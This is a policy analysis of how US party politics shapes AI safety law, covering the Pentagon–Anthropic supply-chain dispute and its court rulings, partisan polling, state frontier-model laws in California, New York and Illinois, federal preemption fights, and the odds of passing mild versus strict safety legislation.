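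In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on the use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated how much AI could add to surveillance.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the limits would have barely restricted the military, and the real disagreement was over who should set them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold "any veto power". Under Secretary Emil Michael said the company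 had expected officials to call it in real time when they needed an exception, which would be a serious drawback in combat.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier the military relies on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

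On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

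Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Trump and Hegseth both presented a disagreement over contract terms as a conflict with the left. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling". In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei told employees that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for supporting AI regulation. Republicans who heard only these descriptions could have concluded that limits on autonomous weapons were a Democratic cause, though neither of the two limits in dispute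 has an obvious connection to DEI. Two months later, however, Anthropic's reputation was still about equally good among Republicans and Democrats.

Anthropic's supporters in court did not divide along party lines either. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

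### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the bans in March and ruled most of them unlawful on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

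Lin relied heavily on the limits of Anthropic's control over Claude. Once the military has installed a Claude model, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Officials' behavior further undermined their case. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, but in her view it could not punish a critic.

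The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April it declined to suspend the designation, giving the military's wartime needs more weight than one company's losses. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

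Both rulings can stand for now because they concern separate designations, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). But the courts also have a more basic disagreement, since Lin found a violation of the Constitution and the appeals court found that Hegseth had stayed within its limits.

The judges' votes only partly match the party of the president who appointed them. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the appeals court's majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. But the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, was also appointed by a Republican, George H. W. Bush. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao had questioned at a May hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Deference to the military on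 security is a long-standing legal principle, so Katsas's and Rao's votes are not good evidence of party loyalty.

The technology trade association CCIA also objected to the appeals ruling, arguing in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major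 cases since 2018.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that all classified work would soon run on other models. The administration is less united than Trump's posts suggest. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in April, and in September Michael had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

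### Is concern about bias more partisan than concern about safety?

Republicans seem more troubled than Democrats by political slant in AI. Among people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment who read no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say ChatGPT was biased against their party. But most people in that group did not have strong opinions about chatbots' politics, so these views could still change.

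The wording of the question creates part of the gap between the parties. If a Democrat and a Republican both think that ChatGPT leans left, only the Republican will call it biased against her party. In blind tests of real answers, people in both parties usually saw a left lean. The parties therefore disagree less about whether language models are slanted than about whom the slant harms.

The parties differ more over discrimination by AI than over AI safety, but the evidence comes mainly from officials. Local officials were somewhat more divided by party on checking hiring software for bias than on rules to make AI safe, a useful comparison because the same people answered both questions. State legislators were much more divided on AI in policing than on AI's risks in general, but policing divides the parties for many reasons besides algorithmic discrimination.

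Voters are much less divided by party on safety, with gaps of only 5 to 7 points on an off switch for the most powerful systems and on putting safety before innovation. Concern about either kind of bias is therefore probably more partisan than concern about safety. How much more is uncertain, because the figures come from different surveys and officials usually divide by party more than voters do.

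A pollster could measure it by asking one group of voters about software that treats races unequally, a second about chatbots that favor a party, and a third about losing control of AI. With 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two partisan gaps would be about 9 points before weighting. A poll that size could distinguish a 30-point gap on discrimination from a 5-point gap on safety, but not a 12-point gap from a 5-point one. Asking the same people all three questions would usually be more precise, though an early question about race could affect their later answers.

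## What a partisan split does to AI safety law

Members of Congress are much further apart on AI than voters are, and this has weakened safety law. A new president cancelled his predecessor's rules, Congress has passed no binding rules for the most powerful models, and states have acted instead. Many of the proposals that could win support from both parties would require little more of companies than disclosure and testing. Party conflict contributed to all of these outcomes, though it was not always the main cause.

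### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first federal attempt to make AI companies report on the safety of their most powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national security. Any company that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and share the results of its safety tests. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

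Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office, in a document that cancelled 78 of Biden's actions. He didn't need a vote in Congress, because a president can cancel an earlier order by signing a new one.

New presidents don't always revoke their predecessors' AI orders. Trump signed orders on AI in 2019 and 2020, including one on trustworthy AI in federal agencies, and Biden left them in force. Trump revoked Biden's own order, probably because it had become a campaign target by 2024. The order covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as dangerous models, so Republicans who disliked the first two parts also ended the safety reports when they got rid of it.

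Biden's administration had also set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to test advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dropping the word "Safety" matters less than it seems to, because the center went on testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Britain's left-leaning Labour government had also changed its own institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" four months earlier.

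Losing the duty to report mattered more. Trump's voluntary evaluation system of June 2026 only partly replaced it, because a company can stop answering the evaluators' questions.

### The votes that a federal law needs

A president can't cancel an act of Congress by signing an order, but such acts are hard to pass. Senators can hold up most bills indefinitely by filibuster, and ending a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 votes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

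Democrats will have a 56–44 Senate majority in January 2027, counting two independents who side with them (Associated Press, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). By December 4, they had won 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173 (Commander, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, 2026). The remaining two seats, both in Louisiana, will be decided in runoffs on December 12. No party has won a House majority this large since 1990 (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026).

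If every Democrat supports a safety bill, the number of Republicans it needs is the threshold minus the number of Democrats:

Ending a filibuster: 60 − 56 = 4

Overriding a veto in the Senate: 67 − 56 = 11

Overriding a veto in the House: 290 − 260 = 30, or 28 if Democrats win both runoffs

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed, Congress elected in 2024 | Republicans needed, Congress elected in 2026 | Share of Republicans, 2026 |
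|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 13 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto, Senate | 67 | 20 | 11 | 25% |
| Override a veto, House | 290 | 75 | 28–30 | 16–17% |

The election made all these steps much easier, but the figures are minimums because they assume every Democrat votes yes. If five Democratic senators sided with the industry, a bill would need 9 Republicans to end a filibuster and 16 to override a veto.

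It looks possible to win the four Republican senators needed to end a filibuster, but not the 11 needed to override a veto. In the NOTUS database, fewer than 15% of Republican members of Congress were generally critical of AI. If that share holds in the new Congress, at most 6 Republicans in the Senate and 26 in the House will be generally critical, too few to override a veto in either chamber. This estimate is rough, because the database covers an earlier Congress and a Republican with mixed views might vote for a mild bill. But to override a veto, Republicans would also have to defy their own president in public, which is harder than voting for the original bill.

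The need for Trump's signature is therefore the main obstacle until January 2029. A Senate majority could vote to abolish the filibuster, but that would not help a bill he was determined to veto. If he wanted a safety law, Democrats would need only four Republican senators for a majority, and could probably find them quickly.

Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes. He vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, and the House voted 322–87 and the Senate 81–13 to override him. The bill included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research. Members cared about the defense bill rather than its AI provisions, so attaching safety rules to a bill that both parties consider essential may be the best way past a veto.

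Deadlock also stops bills that would weaken regulation. Republicans will hold 44 seats in the new Senate, so those who want to override state AI laws will need 16 Democratic votes to reach the 60 required to end a filibuster. They also won't control which bills reach a vote. If Congress does nothing, state laws stay in force unless a court blocks them.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws aimed at preventing serious harm from the most powerful AI models, often called frontier models. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three, but the votes were more partisan in some states than in others.

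The state Senate's unanimous vote for California's SB 53 does not show bipartisan support for the rules that made the bill important, because they were added later. The Senate voted 37–0 in May 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), with all ten Republican senators in favor (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The year before, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and then asked a group of experts for advice (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). A California Senate press release dates their final report to June 17, three weeks after the vote. SB 53's sponsor, Scott Wiener, drew on that report when he added rules on how large companies handle catastrophic risks.

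Support fell once those rules were in the bill. In September the Assembly passed it 59–7, with 14 members not voting, and the Senate approved the changes 29–8. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the 59 Assembly members in favor, who included four of the chamber's 20 Republicans. At most seven Republicans voted no, so at least nine did not vote. They may have disliked the bill without wanting to be on record against AI safety.

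New York's RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53 but won far more Republican support. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In June 2025 the state Senate passed it 58–1, with Republicans voting 21–0 in favor, and the Assembly passed it 119–22, with Republicans voting 24–22 in favor. Strict safety rules evidently don't always produce a party-line vote. But Republicans knew that the bill would pass without them, so they risked little by voting for it, and Trump had not yet targeted state AI laws himself.

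Illinois was the first state to require large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect in 2028. Democrats held more than three fifths of the seats in both chambers, so they did not need Republican votes.

Democrats weakened both the California and New York laws. An earlier draft of the California bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final votes. They also replaced a duty to describe testing procedures "in specific detail" with a duty to describe the company's general approach. Democrats held three quarters of the seats in each chamber, so they can't have made these changes to win over Republicans. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025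 only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Counting Colorado's retreat from its law on algorithmic discrimination, three Democratic governors have insisted on milder AI laws. All three worried about driving away business. States have more reason to worry about this than the federal government, because a company can leave California more easily than it can leave the United States.

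The final version of SB 53 mostly makes companies disclose information, and it doesn't let the state stop a model's release. A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents, and may not punish employees who warn the authorities about a serious danger. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) called these requirements "commonsense guardrails".

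These laws can still affect people in other states, since anyone can read a safety framework that a company publishes to comply with California law. But they can replace only part of what a federal law could do, because state regulators can't negotiate with China, control exports or see classified intelligence about attacks on AI companies.

### The fight over preemption

House Republicans first tried to stop state AI laws by putting a ten-year ban on most state and local AI regulation in the 2025 budget bill. They chose that bill because the Senate can pass a budget measure with a simple majority, as long as its contents affect spending or taxes. To meet this condition, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, turned the ban into a requirement for states that wanted certain federal broadband money.

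The Senate removed the ban on July 1, 2025, by 99–1. That margin greatly exaggerates how much Republican senators disliked preemption. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version two days earlier, then decided it could weaken laws protecting children and musicians. Once she turned against it, the ban was certain to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected to losing their powers. Congress offered them no national rules in return, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat a bill that combined preemption with real safety standards.

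Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and restrict some broadband funding for the states that had them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government still has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.

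The order didn't stop Democratic states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. The order might have had more effect on Republican legislators, who have more to lose by defying Trump. If so, frontier AI laws could look like a Democratic project only because Republican states didn't write any.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One of the most ambitious is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of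 AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, which would protect them from cancellation by a future president (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

The draft had sponsors from both parties, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

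A ban on laws about developing models would clearly cover SB 53 and similar laws. A state could probably still regulate how a landlord or an employer uses a finished model, though companies would argue in court about where development ends and use begins. The Tech Times headline suggests a freeze on consumer protection in general, which is probably too broad.

Preemption is the most likely basis for a deal, because each side has something the other wants. AI companies and most Republicans want one set of national rules, and supporters of safety rules want those rules to be strict. Before the election, Democrats who refused a deal risked Republicans passing preemption without safety standards. From January, Democrats can block such a bill, so Republicans will have to offer more to get preemption. But if Trump's lawsuits lead courts to strike down the state laws, Democrats will have less to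 bargain with.

### Disclosure, testing and the power to block a model

The mildest AI safety rules only require a company to publish what it does about risks. Stricter rules require it to have outsiders test its models or audit its safety work. A duty of care goes further by making the company legally responsible for taking reasonable precautions. The strictest rules let the government stop a model's release or training. Politicians who disagree about how much government should do can usually agree on disclosure first because it is the mildest requirement. Mild state AI bills have tended to attract both parties for the same reason.

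| Measure | Strictest tool | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure and incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | Takes effect in 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Trump's order of June 2026 | Voluntary evaluation | Signed |
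| Obernolte and Trahan's bill | Audits twice a year | Released as a draft in June |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Power to block unsafe models | Under negotiation when reported |
| Anthropic's bill | Power to block a model through a court | Leaked in October |
| Amodei's proposal | Power to block risky training | Published in November |

The measures now in force or signed are all milder than the strictest federal proposals. The Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state laws, which fits the bargain described above of stricter national rules in exchange for preemption. But negotiators often give up the strictest parts of a draft first, as they did with California's audits.

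Anthropic's bill shows how much the details of a power to block models can matter. Politico published the confidential text in October, while the company was circulating it in Congress. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be very hard to prove before anyone had used the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

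In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. The phrase means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors. Sacks has a point, since Anthropic already employs people to do much of this work and a smaller rival might not be able to afford them. Lawmakers can limit that problem by exempting smaller companies. New York, for example, applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.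 It is also not obvious why a company seeking an advantage would ask for outsiders in its offices and a government veto over its own training runs.

His reply may matter more for its effect on Republicans than as an argument about Amodei's plan. They can use it to oppose safety rules as favors to big companies without denying that AI is dangerous. Many Republican voters want stricter rules and distrust AI companies, so this argument is more useful to opponents of regulation than dismissing the danger.

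### Does safety policy have to stay bipartisan?

Some supporters of AI safety consider it urgent to keep the issue from becoming partisan. Their argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will be dangerous for many years, so protection has to last.
2. Control of the government passes back and forth between the parties.
3. If one party makes AI safety its cause, the other will come to oppose it.
4. A party that opposes safety rules will cancel or cripple them once it is in power.

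If all four premises are true, rules that depend on one party's support will eventually lapse, and for a sufficiently dangerous technology one lapse could be enough for disaster. The second premise is hard to dispute. The first depends on which rules AI turns out to need. If basic testing would prevent most disasters, partisanship is a fairly small worry, because even a hostile party would probably keep some of the tests. It is a much bigger worry if safety requires strict limits on training.

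Gun control supports the third premise. Americans debated it mostly as a way to prevent crime until the late 1970s, when activists who opposed restrictions took over the National Rifle Association at its 1977 convention. The parties then moved far apart on the issue. But gun control also shows the premise's limits, since large majorities in both parties still support some rules, such as keeping guns from people under restraining orders for domestic violence.

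The third premise also fails for some issues. In 1988, under a Republican president, the Senate voted 83–0 to approve the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Scientists had found a clear hole in the ozone layer, and manufacturers were already developing substitutes for the chemicals that caused it. There is no comparably clear evidence of damage from AI yet, and no cheap substitute for a powerful model.

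The opposing view is that important laws often pass because one party cares enough to spend time and risk its popularity on them. Even a proposal without opponents may have nobody pushing for it. The members of the 2024 House task force all agreed, for example, but two years later Congress still had not passed a safety law for powerful models. A committed party can also help without a majority, by funding research, staffing agencies and passing laws in the states it controls.

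Laws on other subjects give a mixed verdict on the fourth premise.

| Law | Support from the other party | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, 1970 | Passed the Senate 73–0 | Still in force, but presidents have repeatedly reversed climate rules made under it |
| Ban on assault weapons, 1994 | 46 House Republicans voted for the crime bill containing it | Expired in 2004 |
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | No Republicans | Survived a repeal vote in 2017, but Congress removed the penalty for going without insurance |
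| Dodd–Frank Act on banking, 2010 | Three Republicans in each chamber | Congress loosened it for many banks in 2018 and kept most of it |
| Clean energy tax credits, 2022 | No Republicans | Congress cut many of them back in 2025 |

Republicans tried for years to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, but failed by 49 votes to 51 in the Senate while they held the presidency and both chambers. Millions of people knew they would lose their insurance, whereas people who benefit from an AI safety law can't see the accident it prevented, so they are less likely to defend it. Dodd–Frank, the financial regulation law passed after the 2008 crisis, is a closer comparison because it also puts costs on a few powerful companies to prevent rare disasters. It has mostly survived, although members of both parties voted to weaken it once memories of the crisis had faded.

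How long a law lasts seems to depend about as much on how Congress writes it as on who votes for it. The assault weapons ban expired because its sponsors had accepted a ten-year limit to get it passed. Clean energy credits were vulnerable because they were part of the tax code, which the Senate can change with a simple majority. A rule that AI companies must test their models would be neither a tax nor spending, so opponents would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it. Biden's executive order had no such protection. Its quick end is a good reason not to rely on executive orders, but it is weak evidence that a law passed by one party would end as quickly.

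Crippling a law is much easier than repealing it, and this part of the fourth premise is stronger. Dodd–Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and in 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop most of their work while the law stayed on the books. Support from both parties when a law passes doesn't guarantee its enforcement either. The Clean Air Act passed almost unanimously in 1970, but presidents have enforced it very differently. An AI law would be harder to cripple if it didn't depend on a single federal agency, for example if companies had to publish the results of independent audits and state attorneys general could sue those that refused.

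The choice between a mild law with support from both parties and a strict law from one depends partly on simple odds. If the strict law would prevent twice as much harm, it is the better bet as long as it is more than half as likely to pass and last. Suppose the mild law has a 60% chance and would prevent 20% of the expected harm, while the strict one has a 40% chance and would prevent 40%:

Mild law: 0.60 × 20% = 12%

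Strict law: 0.40 × 40% = 16%

These numbers are invented, and they ignore the possibility that a failed partisan campaign could turn the other party against mild rules it would have accepted. If failure cut the chance of ever passing the mild law from 60% to 20%, it would reduce expected protection by 8 points, or 4.8 points on average given a 60% chance of failure. But if supporters could return to the mild law after failing, even at the lower odds, they would regain 2.4 points on average (0.60 × 0.20 × 20%), and the strict law would still offer more expected protection, at 18.4%. If the strict law had only a 20% chance of success, that figure would fall to 11.2%, below the mild law's 12%. So the dispute is largely about how likely a strict law is to pass and survive.

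In Congress that likelihood is close to zero before 2029, because Democrats can't override a veto alone. Until then they can pass strict laws in states they control and seek a milder federal law that Trump would sign. The federal law would probably have to preempt state laws. If a three-year freeze on state laws began in mid-2027, it would last until mid-2030, more than a year into the next presidency. A mild law on those terms could leave the country with weaker rules than the states would have written. A mild law without preemption would carry little of that risk, because states could keep adding to it.
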